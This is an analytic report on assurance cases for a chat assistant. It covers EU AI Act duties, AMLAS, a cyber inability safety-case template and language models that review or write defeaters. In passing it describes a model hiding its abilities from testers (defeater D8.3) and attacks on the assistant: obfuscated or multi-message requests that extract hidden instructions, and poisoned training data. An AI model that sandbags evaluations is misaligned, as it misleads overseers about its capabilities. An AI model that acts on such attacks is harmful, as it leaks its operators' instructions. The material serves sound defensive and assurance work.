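The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Momcilovic and colleagues count at least 20 duties in it that concern security, safety or robustness. One of them, in Article 15(5), explicitly requires protection from adversarial attacks. Others relate to attacks only through the harm that an attack may cause. For example, *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities that supervise the market. A general chat assistant is probably not high-risk, but one that an employer uses to filter job applications would be.

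Momcilovic and colleagues do not mention a goal that restates either article when they describe the elements of their two arguments. The company could write one for Article 15(5), such as "Release 4 meets the requirement for protection against attacks in Article 15(5)", with the current legal text and the intended use as context. G1 would support only part of this goal, since it covers only disclosure of the hidden instructions. The company would need further goals for poisoning and for attacks that change the assistant's decisions about applicants.

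The team expects legal defeaters as well as technical ones. For example, the company might argue that the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to its product, but that argument may fail without any attack if a customer starts using the assistant to screen applicants.

Article 73 needs a different kind of goal because it concerns what the company does, such as "The company reports every serious incident involving the assistant to the competent authority". The evidence would be a reporting procedure, the people assigned to it and records of past reports or drills. A successful attack that contradicts G1 need not contradict this goal, and the company's prompt report of the attack could support the goal. A more relevant counterclaim would be that customers have no way to tell the company about harm.

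Momcilovic and colleagues treat any unintended output that reaches a user as an incident. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Most disclosures of hidden instructions would lead to none of these. The team points out an unclear case in which a later guardrail repeatedly stops an output that could have caused serious harm. No reportable harm follows, but a regulator might still see the repetition as a sign of poor risk management.

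The dates changed in 2026. With the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, legislators postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The amended timetable is in the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, and Leaseurope, a federation for the leasing industry, gives the date for systems that are part of other products:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
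|---|---|---|
| Article 15(5), protection from attacks | Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15(5), protection from attacks | Providers of high-risk systems embedded in products | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73, reports of serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |

Article 73 (last row) formally applies already, because it is outside the postponed part of the Act. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so it is doubtful whether Article 73 binds any provider before December 2027. In September 2025, when the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance, its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still described the duty as one that providers "will be required" to meet.

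Companies that develop general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. These duties now seem stricter than Momcilovic and colleagues suggested in 2024, when they described them as largely limited to factsheets, with additional requirements for models that pose systemic risks. According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from these companies, run its own evaluations and request corrections. She objects that the companies still largely decide what counts as an adequate justification for their safety decisions. A GSN diagram would put those justifications where a regulator could find and challenge them, although the company would still write them.

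### AMLAS and the stages of building a model

The fortiss and IBM arguments add guardrails around a finished model. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as AMLAS, covers how developers build the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues wrote it for learned components of larger systems, such as the part of a self-driving car that detects pedestrians. It divides the work into six stages and supplies a GSN pattern for each, which the developer fills in with claims and evidence about the component.

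York published AMLAS in February 2021, three months before version 3 of the GSN standard introduced a notation for challenges. Its main concern is safety, and robustness there usually means coping with natural variation, such as a change in the light. But the stages are a useful guide to where an attack does its damage. The company's input filter is a learned component with a narrow job, so it suits the method better than the whole assistant does. These are possible counterclaims for the filter, one for each stage:

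| AMLAS stage | What the developer has to show | Possible counterclaim about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | What the component does and which system requirements it must meet | The scope leaves out text from web pages |
| Safety requirements | The component's requirements reflect what the system needs | The requirements cover spelling mistakes but not deliberate disguises |
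| Data management | The data suit the requirements | Someone planted mislabelled requests in the training data |
| Model learning | The development process produced a suitable model | The developers tuned the filter to known attacks |
| Model verification | The model meets its requirements on data kept apart from development | The verification set contains no adaptive attacks |
| Model deployment | The component still meets its requirements in the larger system | The deployed assistant decodes text after the filter has checked it |

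A test of the filter alone could easily miss the deployment example. The filter might correctly judge that an encoded message looks harmless, but another part of the assistant might then decode the message and pass it to the model. The assistant could therefore be vulnerable even if every claim about the filter's accuracy were true.

The second stage of AMLAS, which covers safety requirements, is likely to be the hardest for a chatbot. Engineers can list the lighting conditions in which a car has to detect pedestrians and collect pictures for each, but a company building a chatbot has no comparable list of ways to disguise a request. It can fill in the AMLAS pattern for safety requirements, but its claim that they are complete will be much weaker than the same claim for a pedestrian detector.

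### The cyber inability template

In the arguments so far, the model is the target of the attack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that might help the attacker. It shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, worked on the template with the Centre for the Governance of AI. The researchers chose CAE over GSN because they thought CAE diagrams were less complicated for newcomers.

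The template works down from the general claim in four steps. First, the developer separates conventional cyberattacks from novel ones. Second, for conventional attacks, the developer describes specific risks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who looks for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Third, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the real activity. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver has to find a hidden string in a computer system. Finally, the developer tests whether the model raises the non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher. The template cannot handle novel attacks this way because nobody knows what to test, so it relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

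Goemans and colleagues distinguish this inability argument from a control argument, in which safeguards prevent the harm, and a trustworthiness argument, in which the model could cause the harm but consistently does not. Different attacks matter for each. A jailbreak is a serious objection to a control argument that relies on guardrails, but not to an inability argument, which has to hold without any safeguards. An inability argument can be attacked on the grounds that the testers underestimated the model or tested the wrong things.

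The template lists eight defeaters:

| Defeater | Doubt | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| D2.1 | Harm from novel attacks may come faster than monitoring can detect and stop it | None worked out |
| D2.2 | Developers have strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw a model | None worked out |
| D3.1 | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
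| D5.1 | Evaluators may choose tasks that the model performs badly on | Have outsiders validate the tasks, or follow a task standard |
| D5.2 | Combined scores may not reflect the full breadth of real ability | The same |
| D8.1 | Others may know better ways to bring out the model's abilities and not disclose them | Set cautious thresholds |
| D8.2 | Attackers may have better training data, or further training may fail to bring out an ability | Set cautious thresholds |
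| D8.3 | A sudden jump in capability may let a model hide its abilities from the testers | Monitor how capabilities grow across a family of models |

These responses are at most a starting point for a developer. Goemans and colleagues leave the details to a full safety case and call for a more systematic way to handle defeaters and decide which matter most. D2.2 is particularly hard to answer with technical evidence, because it concerns whether a company would carry out its own emergency plan if that cost it money.

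Several of these doubts apply to the chat assistant. D5.1 suggests the counterclaim "The test team chose disguises that the filter was known to block", which would challenge the link from G3 to Sn2. A good argument for a commercial product needs counterclaims about attackers and about a developer with a reason to make the tests easy. The fortiss and IBM arguments include only the first of these.

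An argument from inability also stops working once a model can do the dangerous task, and the developer then has to argue from control or trustworthiness. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI relied partly on trustworthiness in a recent release. It deployed GPT-6 Astra although monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

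She also gives an example of the judgements that testers have to make. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This may overstate what the model can do, but that is the safer mistake in an inability argument. In GSN, OpenAI could record the choice as a justification, so that a reviewer could see it was a choice.

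### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Goemans and colleagues designed their template for the decision to release a model. Feakins and colleagues object to arguments that begin so late, and a model can also cause harm inside the company while still in training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) sets out guidelines for training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI believes that any such run with a frontier model should continue only if it has structured safety documentation.

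Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. The guidelines therefore describe what a future safety case should contain and are not evidence that OpenAI has completed one.

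*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's safety recommendations for training runs, which the company was still putting into practice internally when it published them. The documentation should cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company confines the model, and how it monitors the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A colleague from outside the training team writes a dissent report identifying flaws in the safety case and independently assessing the risk, and the training team has to respond. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run.

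The dissent report serves the same purpose as a set of counterclaims. It also addresses Tim Kelly's complaint that safety cases lack critics, because it makes criticism somebody's job. GSN does not require this, so a company can follow every rule in the standard without anyone looking for objections. But a written exchange between two teams can leave it unclear which claim each objection concerns and whether the response resolved it. If the critic drew the objections in GSN, senior reviewers could see which ones were unanswered before deciding whether to use their veto.

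OpenAI also connects a successful objection to an action. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security vulnerability, OpenAI should activate a plan to pause all affected runs. In the assistant's diagram, a cross over G1 has no such effect, and the assistant stays online until a person decides to withdraw it. The company behind the assistant could do the same as OpenAI by deciding, before release, which counterclaims would make it switch the assistant off.

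*LLMs as Judges* (2025) is closer in notation to the assistant's diagram than OpenAI's guidelines are. It represents defeaters with GSN's own dialectic extension, whereas the fortiss and IBM team used Assurance 2.0. It also adopts the standard's confusing second usage of "rebuttal" and "undercutting". The paper is about using language models to review assurance cases, so the model examines the argument rather than being its subject.

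## How people and language models review a diagram

Once the company has drawn its argument and the counterclaims, someone else has to decide whether to believe the argument. The assistant's diagram fits on a page, but *LLMs as Judges* mentions an air traffic control safety case that runs to more than 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of such cases often have to do "industrial archaeology", digging the argument out of the text, and may end up commenting mainly on its presentation. Authors make this worse when they assume reviewers know the system as well as they do.

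SCSC recommends a four-stage review from a 2007 paper by Tim Kelly. Reviewers work out what the argument is, look for structural mistakes such as a claim with no support, check that they have enough documentation to understand every term, and then judge whether the reasons are good enough. Each stage takes more thought and knowledge of the system than the one before. A program can do much of the structural checking, so people should spend most of their time on the last stage.

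### What to read, and in what order

A reviewer can start at the top goal and work down, leaving the counterclaims until they understand the claims that those dispute.

| What to read | Question to ask | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| The top goal, its context and assumptions | What event would make this false, and for which version of the system? | A key word has no definition |
| Each inference | If everything below were true, could the goal above still be false? | The strategy leaves out a case |
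| Each item of evidence | Does the document cover this claim, this version and these settings? | The test used another version of the model |
| Each counterclaim, with its status and response | Who decided its status, and on what evidence? | Someone closed it without evidence |

Reviewers can quickly find vague wording in the top goal by describing an event that would make the goal false, because two reviewers will often disagree about whether the event counts. The company defined disclosure as conveying the substance of an instruction in any wording, but only when it wrote CG4, after the tests in Sn1 and Sn2. A reviewer should ask whether the testers used the same definition when they marked their 500 responses.

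To check the inferences, the reviewer accepts that the assistant refuses direct requests and that the filter blocks obfuscated ones, then looks for another way to obtain the instructions. For example, a user might spread a request over several messages, each harmless and in plain English. S1 has no goal that covers this case, and no amount of evidence under G2 and G3 would fill the gap.

SCSC lists six things to consider when judging an inference: coverage, dependency, definition, directness, relevance and robustness. The missing case in S1 is a coverage problem. Dependency is harder to see because the diagram shows G2 and G3 as separate branches. If the testers used one program to mark both the direct and the obfuscated attempts, a fault in that program would weaken both goals.

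The reviewer has to open each evidence document. In the assistant's case, they would compare the model version, filter and settings in the obfuscation test report with those in the configuration document that C1 refers to. The two no longer match because the engineers have updated the filter.

Last, the reviewer checks the counterclaims, including any that the author has moved to a hidden layer or a separate file. CG2 answers CG1, but CG3, which is about adapted attacks, and CG4 are still open. If an engineer crosses out CG3 with the note "Filter team confident", the reviewer should reopen it, because the note is not evidence about adapted attacks. The reviewer should also reopen CG4 if someone crosses it out and cites Sn2, because that test is too small to refute it.

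### Whether the notation helps human reviewers

Very few controlled studies have tested whether reviewers find more faults in a GSN diagram than in the same argument written as prose, or whether explicit counterclaims help them. Most of the evidence is about what people prefer to use.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had experience with structured notations such as GSN. Many thought the notations helped them organise information, but four had negative opinions. One complained that the notations add unnecessary things, such as contexts and packages, when arguments are about premises and reasoning. Practitioners could find a diagram pleasant to work with and still miss faults in it.

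A reader who dislikes diagrams may give up before reaching the argument. In *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, Heavner and Holloway (2017) note that readers of a graphical notation must learn what each symbol means and where to start. They offer two alternatives, a table and a structured prose document. The prose version states the conclusion, lists the supporting claims from the top down, and then argues for them from the bottom up. They changed the order because psychological studies suggest that readers solve problems better when a text does not follow its outline. Those studies were not about safety reviews, and Heavner and Holloway do not compare their formats with GSN or with each other. Still, the company could easily give reviewers a prose version of its diagram as well.

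The main argument for explicit counterclaims is that they help guard against confirmation bias, which Bloomfield and colleagues also worry about. But *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* cautions that even eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will find every relevant objection.

A simple experiment could test whether counterclaims help reviewers find faults. Researchers could plant known faults in an assurance case, give half the reviewers a version with counterclaims and half a version without, and count the faults found and false alarms in each group. Counterclaims might encourage reviewers to look for more problems, or they might persuade reviewers that somebody had already looked for them.

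### Defeater Cards

A counterclaim such as CG1 is one sentence in a box, but a reviewer needs to know much more about it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for each defeater. The researchers derived 16 documentation criteria from a review of 46 papers and their own experience of building safety cases. The criteria cover where a defeater came from, whether outsiders can audit the process, why the defeater matters and where it applies, how good the response is, and how the debate about it went.

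The card arranges this information under what, why, who, when, where and how, with some metadata at the top and comments at the bottom. The company could fill it in like this for CG1:

| Part of the card | Entry for CG1 |
|---|---|
| Metadata | ID: CG1. Tag: input filter. Type: contextual. Version: 2, revised after the retest. Date: day of the red-team test. Status: open, because CG3 has no answer |
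| What? | Affected element: G3. Description: requests in mixed character sets pass the input filter. Source: red-team log, release 4 (CSn1) |
| Why? | Rationale: G3 states that the filter blocks obfuscated requests, and these got through. Underlying assumption: the red team attacked the configuration in C1. Severity: high, because G1 has no other support concerning obfuscated requests |
| Who? | The red team found the problem. The filter's engineers fixed it and ran the retest. Nobody used automated tools |
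| When? | Trigger: a request mixes character sets. Frequency: unknown, because the log omits failed attempts. Phase: testing of release 4 |
| Where? | The input filter, for text typed into the chat window |
| How? | Mitigation: updated filter (CG2). Reliability: it blocked every replayed request (CSn2). Limitation: nobody has tested adapted requests (CG3). Residual risk: a new disguise may reach the model. Reopen if: the filter changes or a user reports a disclosure |
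| Comments | Someone other than the filter's engineers should run the next test |

Filling in the card exposes two weaknesses that the diagram does not show. The company does not know how often the attack works, and the engineers who wrote the fix also tested it.

Gohar and colleagues keep these details out of the diagram because earlier attempts to add them made the argument unwieldy. They also found that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". To answer the questions on the card, an author must explain how the failure would happen and how much it would matter.

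They try the card on two systems, a small drone that has to detect and avoid other aircraft and a molecular program in which DNA strands carry out logical operations. The drone's safety argument relied on several sensors for redundancy, but the card records that when individual sensors are badly calibrated, combining their readings can amplify the errors.

The drone card also shows that a complete form can contain mistakes. It lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a violation of a 2-second limit, but such delays could still be under 2 seconds. The proposed mitigation keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which would not fix the radar clutter that is also in the problem description. A reviewer can at least notice such gaps when the problem and the response are on the same page.

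Gohar and colleagues have published 12 more cards, but they leave user studies to future work. So nobody has shown that reviewers who use cards find more faults, or that the cards are worth the time they take to fill in. The researchers also warn of "defeater hacking", where a developer selects or leaves out defeaters to make a case look robust. For example, the company could write a flawless card for CG1 and none for CG3.

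### Language models as writers of counterclaims

A Defeater Card helps only after somebody has thought of an objection. Language models can produce objections quickly. *CoDefeater* (2024), by four of the researchers who later developed the cards, was an early attempt to use the models for this.

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for parts of two industrial assurance cases. One case, with 317 nodes, was for an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The other, with 506 nodes, was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own beam. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25 per cent of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors.

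That is about 43 useful objections, which could be valuable in cases that experts had already worked on. But somebody had to read four objections for every one the developers confirmed. At ten minutes each, that would be 40 minutes of work per confirmed objection.

Most of the other objections made sense. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Viger (2025) says that only about 5 per cent contained hallucinations beyond repair. About 52 per cent gave concrete information about what was wrong, where it was in the argument and why it mattered. The talk's example of a useless objection is that there might be an unconsidered factor somewhere in the cruise control case. A better one is that the case does not consider incorrect sensor inputs, and it specifies the claim about test objectives that this would undermine.

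Viger also describes a study in which eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases. They added about 32 per cent of the generated defeaters to their cases and found the method especially useful as a check after their own first attempt. People alone identified about 23 per cent of the defeaters, and the model alone identified about 30 per cent. The study was small, and practitioners may have added some incorrect defeaters, but the results suggest that people and models identify different defeaters.

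Viger argues that hallucinations are less dangerous when a model raises objections than in other safety work, because a false objection makes engineers too cautious, whereas invented evidence for a claim makes them too confident. This is a good reason to use models as critics before using them as authors. False objections still take reviewers' time, and a team that has worked through 171 objections may feel surer than it should that nothing is missing.

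*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a NASA survey by Graydon and Lehman, found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments. Six proposed using models to generate defeaters. Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the proposed use worked, and some of these studies quizzed the model about the notation. A model could pass such a quiz and still be bad at critiquing arguments.

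According to *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), the survey also raises a problem with what counts as a defeater. Some researchers use the word for hazards and failure conditions, which differ from flaws in the logic of an argument. For example, "An attacker may disguise a request" describes a threat that the company already knows about and addresses in G3, whereas "The test report does not show that the filter blocked anything" describes a flaw in the argument. A model could list many threats of the first kind without reviewing the argument.

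### Scoring the counterclaims automatically

People often disagree about which objections are good, which complicates having a program sort them if models can write objections faster than people can read them. In the work by Viger and colleagues, two reviewers scored the what, where and why of each defeater as 0 (missing), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). Their scores for the "why" matched on 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, or 56 per cent.

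That sounds tolerable until one considers how often they would agree by chance. Both reviewers gave mostly 2s, so they would have agreed about 57 per cent of the time even if their scores were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02,

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the other parts of the defeaters, kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.44.

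Rohlinger and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the scores for "what" and "why". They converted each defeater's text into a list of numbers with BERT, a language model from 2018, and added information about its place in the argument. They trained mostly on defeaters where the two reviewers agreed, and tested on 92 where the reviewers gave different scores for at least one part. Their preferred classifier had an average F1 score of 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

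The 0.84 is much less impressive than it looks, because an answer appears to count as right if it matches either reviewer. When one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, a program that always answers 2 would be right every time. The classifier nearly always gave a 2, the top score, doing so in 169 of its 184 ratings. Compared with each reviewer separately, its F1 score was only between 0.43 and 0.69.

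Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the classifier agreed with individual reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other. But the researchers had picked the test defeaters because the reviewers disagreed about them, which made agreement among the reviewers look very low. A program that rates almost all objections as excellent would also be of little help to a company with 171 of them to sort.

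### Language models as reviewers

*LLMs as Judges* has language models do the whole review, using SCSC's four stages as the criteria. The researchers converted GSN diagrams into structured text and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four assurance cases. They tried a plain prompt, a prompt with step-by-step instructions, and one that also included an example of a finished review. They ran each combination five times and obtained 960 reviews.

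The models rated each case from 1, for perfect, to 5, for totally flawed. Their average ratings were all near the middle of the scale, between 2.5 and 3.75, but their individual ratings agreed only about as much as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. DeepSeek-R1 was usually the harshest, so a developer could get a better score by choosing a different model.

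The written comments were more useful than the ratings. One of the researchers scored every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when it had both instructions and an example. The reviews were generally most useful on structural mistakes. Criticism of the argument itself, which matters most, averaged between 2.7 and 3.55 for usefulness, even with detailed instructions.

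Some of the structural reviews were also wrong. The case for a pain-relief pump had two different goals labelled G3, only one of which had support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked it. All four models sometimes missed undeveloped goals, and none consistently found every duplicated label, which ordinary software can do reliably.

These four models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the error rates are probably out of date. Better models would not fix the study's design, though, because the researchers had no complete list of the faults in the four cases. Their scores measure how helpful the reviews seemed to one person, not what share of the faults the models found.

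### Checking structure and authorship

*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) uses graph neural networks, which learn from the connections between an argument's elements as well as their text. One task was to predict whether two elements should be linked. A tool that did this well could point a reviewer to missing or odd links.

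The researchers measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a program gives a real link a higher score than a pair of elements with no link. Guessing gives 0.5. When they trained and tested on arguments people had written, a network called UniGraph scored 0.855 and a simpler one, GraphSAGE, scored 0.796. Three small language models that were given only the text scored between 0.509 and 0.588. This shows that the structure is informative, but it doesn't show how well a large current model would do.

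Training only on arguments written by GPT-4o reduced UniGraph's score on human arguments to 0.667 and GraphSAGE's to 0.636. Human and model-written arguments evidently differ in how their elements connect. UniGraph scored 0.868 when trained on a mixture of both kinds, about as well as when trained on human arguments alone.

The other task was to tell whether a person or a language model had written an argument. The best networks were right in about 97 per cent of the 72 test cases. Since a model wrote 61 of those arguments, always answering "model" would have been right in 85 per cent of cases.

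The networks may also have learned something other than authorship. In the full collection, 39 of the 46 human-written cases were drone safety arguments in a tree format, while all the model-written cases were in GSN. The model-written cases originally had no links, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them with a separate prompt. They acknowledge that the networks might be detecting the effects of that prompt.

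They suggest using such a detector to flag model-written arguments for closer inspection, but do not present either task as a measure of whether an argument is sound. A link can be wrong even if it is typical of links in other arguments. For example, the flawed link from G3 to Sn2 joins a claim about a filter to a test report with a matching title, so the network would probably treat it as normal.

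### Plausible objections, missed objections and similar models

Models easily produce objections that sound serious but would apply to almost any argument. *LLMs as Judges* gives an example from DeepSeek-R1's review of a self-driving system, where two goals cited the same operating logs. The model objected that the logs might not support both goals if they did not cover both design and operation comprehensively. The same is true of almost any evidence, and the model had not found anything missing from the logs. For the assistant, a reviewer could send back any objection that begins with "if" so that somebody can check whether the condition is true.

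Some irrelevant objections are the developer's fault. The models in *LLMs as Judges* criticised references to external documents because the researchers did not have those documents to give them. The company should expect objections about missing definitions if it gives a model only the diagram and not the configuration document that contains them.

Missed objections are harder to deal with because nobody knows how many there are. The company can make a rough estimate by having a person and a model review the argument separately. Suppose the person finds 12 valid objections, the model finds 10, and six are the same. If each objection's chance of being found by the model does not depend on whether the person found it, the estimated total is

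12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the two reviewers have found 16 of an estimated 20 or so problems, so about four remain. The estimate is probably too low, because both reviewers are likely to notice the same obvious problems.

This matters most when the second reviewer is a similar model. If two copies of one model each find the same ten objections, the formula gives a total of ten, which suggests that nothing is missing even though both copies may lack the same knowledge. A model that left multi-message requests out of S1 could easily miss them again when reviewing it. *LLMs as Judges* does not test this, because people wrote all its cases. A model from another developer may help, but the two may have learned from much of the same text.

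Security reviews also carry a risk that most safety reviews do not. The company's red-team log contains many requests written to manipulate language models, and a model that reads the log as evidence could follow one. The company should have a person check the log, or give the model a description of the attacks instead. It can reasonably let a model add counterclaims to the diagram, but a person who has read the evidence should decide when to cross one out.

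## Checking a diagram by formal rules

Software can check a GSN diagram's form, for example whether every link is permitted, whether the arrows run in a circle, and whether any goal lacks support. It can also work out how a successful counterclaim affects the rest of the argument and look for missing or old evidence. None of these checks shows that a statement in the diagram is true. If someone replaced the text of G3 with a false statement and left the boxes and arrows alone, the results would be the same.

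A program can check more if someone translates the argument into logic. *PLACIDUS* (2024) treats a strategy as the claim that the upper goal holds whenever all the goals below it are true. For S1, let D(r) mean that request r is direct, O(r) that it is obfuscated, and L(r) that it leads to disclosure. If G2 and G3 are both worded as claims about disclosure, the company argues from

D(r) → ¬L(r) and O(r) → ¬L(r), for every r,

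to the conclusion that ¬L(r) for every r. A theorem prover would reject this step until the company added the premise

D(r) ∨ O(r), for every r,

which means that every request is direct or obfuscated. With that premise written down, a reviewer could object that a request spread over several harmless messages is neither. The prover can't tell whether the premise is true, but it does force the company to state it.

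This kind of translation takes a lot of work, as *PLACIDUS* acknowledges, and most authors write their arguments in ordinary language. According to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), the semantics of GSN "remain largely informal". People who write checking software therefore have to decide for themselves what a cross over G3 means for the other boxes, and they have made different choices.

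### OntoGSN and its queries

fortiss released OntoGSN in February 2025 and revised it in January 2026. It is an ontology, which is a machine-readable description of the kinds of thing in a subject and the relations between them. Authors record their arguments as triples, which are statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "G3 supportedBy Sn2". A rule is an if-then statement that lets a program derive new triples from existing ones.

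Bueno Momčilović went through the GSN standard sentence by sentence three times and turned its requirements into rules for OntoGSN. The published paper reports 468 assertions and 58 rules, although the online documentation lists only 51 rules. According to the paper, OntoGSN does not check whether the text inside an element is grammatical or makes sense.

OntoGSN handles some formal checks well. For example, it marks two elements as invalid if they share an identifier, a fault the models in *LLMs as Judges* did not find consistently.

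OntoGSN is less good at catching forbidden links. Suppose someone draws a SupportedBy arrow from Sn2, a solution, to a goal. OntoGSN states that these arrows start from goals and strategies, so a reasoner, the program that draws conclusions from an ontology, would infer that Sn2 is a goal or a strategy as well as a solution, rather than reject the arrow. It would report an error only if the ontology also stated that a solution cannot be a goal or a strategy, and fortiss deliberately leaves out broad exclusions of this kind so that other people can extend the ontology. The wrong arrow would therefore probably pass. The fortiss *Development Notes* mention plans to add SHACL, a language for specifying what data must look like, which would suit this check better.

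OntoGSN's rules can also miss circular arguments. They cover loops of two or three elements, but two goals that support each other through two strategies form a loop of four. A query with the line `?x gsn:supportedBy+ ?x` would find loops of any length, because the plus sign matches one or more links.

The paper includes 15 test questions that OntoGSN should be able to answer, five each for assurance engineers, domain experts and auditors. One asks which goals or strategies the defeater "Jailbreak" affects. Bueno Momčilović describes the query in words, and in the query language SPARQL it looks roughly like this:

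```
SELECT ?target WHERE {
  ?d a gsn:Defeater ;
     gsn:statement ?text ;
     gsn:challenges ?target .
  VALUES ?type { gsn:Goal gsn:Strategy }
  ?target a ?type .
  FILTER(CONTAINS(LCASE(?text), "jailbreak"))
}
```

Names with a question mark stand for anything that fits. The program finds defeaters whose text contains "jailbreak" and lists the goals and strategies they challenge.

If the company searched for "mixed character sets" instead, it would get G3, because CG1 contains that phrase and challenges G3. It would also get CG1, because CG2 contains the phrase and challenges CG1. The list would not include S1 or G1, although both depend on G3, because the query follows only the Challenges link. "Affected" therefore means "directly challenged" here. The company could add the line `?affected gsn:supportedBy* ?target` and ask for `?affected`, which would also return everything above a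 challenged element. But that would list G1 even if the challenge had no merit.

Another test question asks which solutions someone added more than 180 days ago:

```
SELECT ?s WHERE {
  ?s a gsn:Solution ;
     gsn:published ?date .
  FILTER(?date < "2024-11-14T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime)
}
```

This query needs `published` to be a date, but in the documentation it is a true-or-false property of a whole argument. A company that followed the documentation would have no dates to compare, and the query would return an empty list. It would also return an empty list if all the evidence were recent, so the company might not notice the mistake.

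Even with proper dates, age is a poor test of whether evidence still applies. Sn2 went out of date when the engineers updated the filter, even if the testers had written the report recently. A three-year-old report that someone added yesterday would pass. One of the other test questions asks how to attach a new file to certain goals every 30 days, which would keep the dates recent regardless of what the files contained. Comparing the filter version in the test report with the one in the configuration document for C1 would be a better test.

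### What OntoGSN's rules do with CG1 to CG3

OntoGSN separates whether an element is true from whether it is valid, which roughly means sound. These are its main rules for challenges:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge Defeat | A valid solution challenges an element | The element is defeated |
| Challenge Doubt | A true goal challenges an element | The element is in doubt |
| Undeveloped Defeat | A goal that is not undeveloped challenges an element that is in doubt | The element is defeated |
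| Defeated Invalidation | An element is defeated | The element is not valid |

Somebody at the company first marks the red-team log, CSn1, as true. Another rule makes a goal true if a true solution supports it, so CG1 becomes true and puts G3 in doubt. Somebody must also record that CG1 is developed, because the reasoner does not infer this from a missing hollow diamond. G3 is then defeated and no longer valid.

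Next, the company adds CG2 and marks the retest report as true. By the same steps, CG2 defeats CG1. CG3 has no evidence attached, but the company knows that nobody has tested adapted attacks, so it marks CG3 as true. This puts CG2 in doubt. If the company attached the test records and marked CG3 as developed, CG2 would be defeated too, so G3, CG1 and CG2 would all be defeated.

The rule that made CG1 true also makes G3 true once the company marks Sn2 as true, which it can do because Sn2 is an accurate report. Reviewers objected to inferring G3 from Sn2 because the report does not show that the filter blocked anything. The paper says that GSN does not automatically propagate truth, so this rule seems to go beyond what Bueno Momčilović intended.

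Undeveloped Defeat also has a gap, because it requires the challenging goal to be developed but not to be true. Suppose G2 faces two counterclaims. One is true but undeveloped, which puts G2 in doubt. The other is developed but false, such as the one based on a forum post with invented instructions. The false counterclaim would then turn the doubt into defeat, although neither counterclaim should defeat G2 on its own.

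When a critic challenges one of several joint links, a rule in OntoGSN inserts the strategy that SCSC requires there, but it also marks the critic's counterclaim as not valid. As written, the rule would also connect the new strategy to unrelated goals, because its formula does not require those goals to have been part of the original step.

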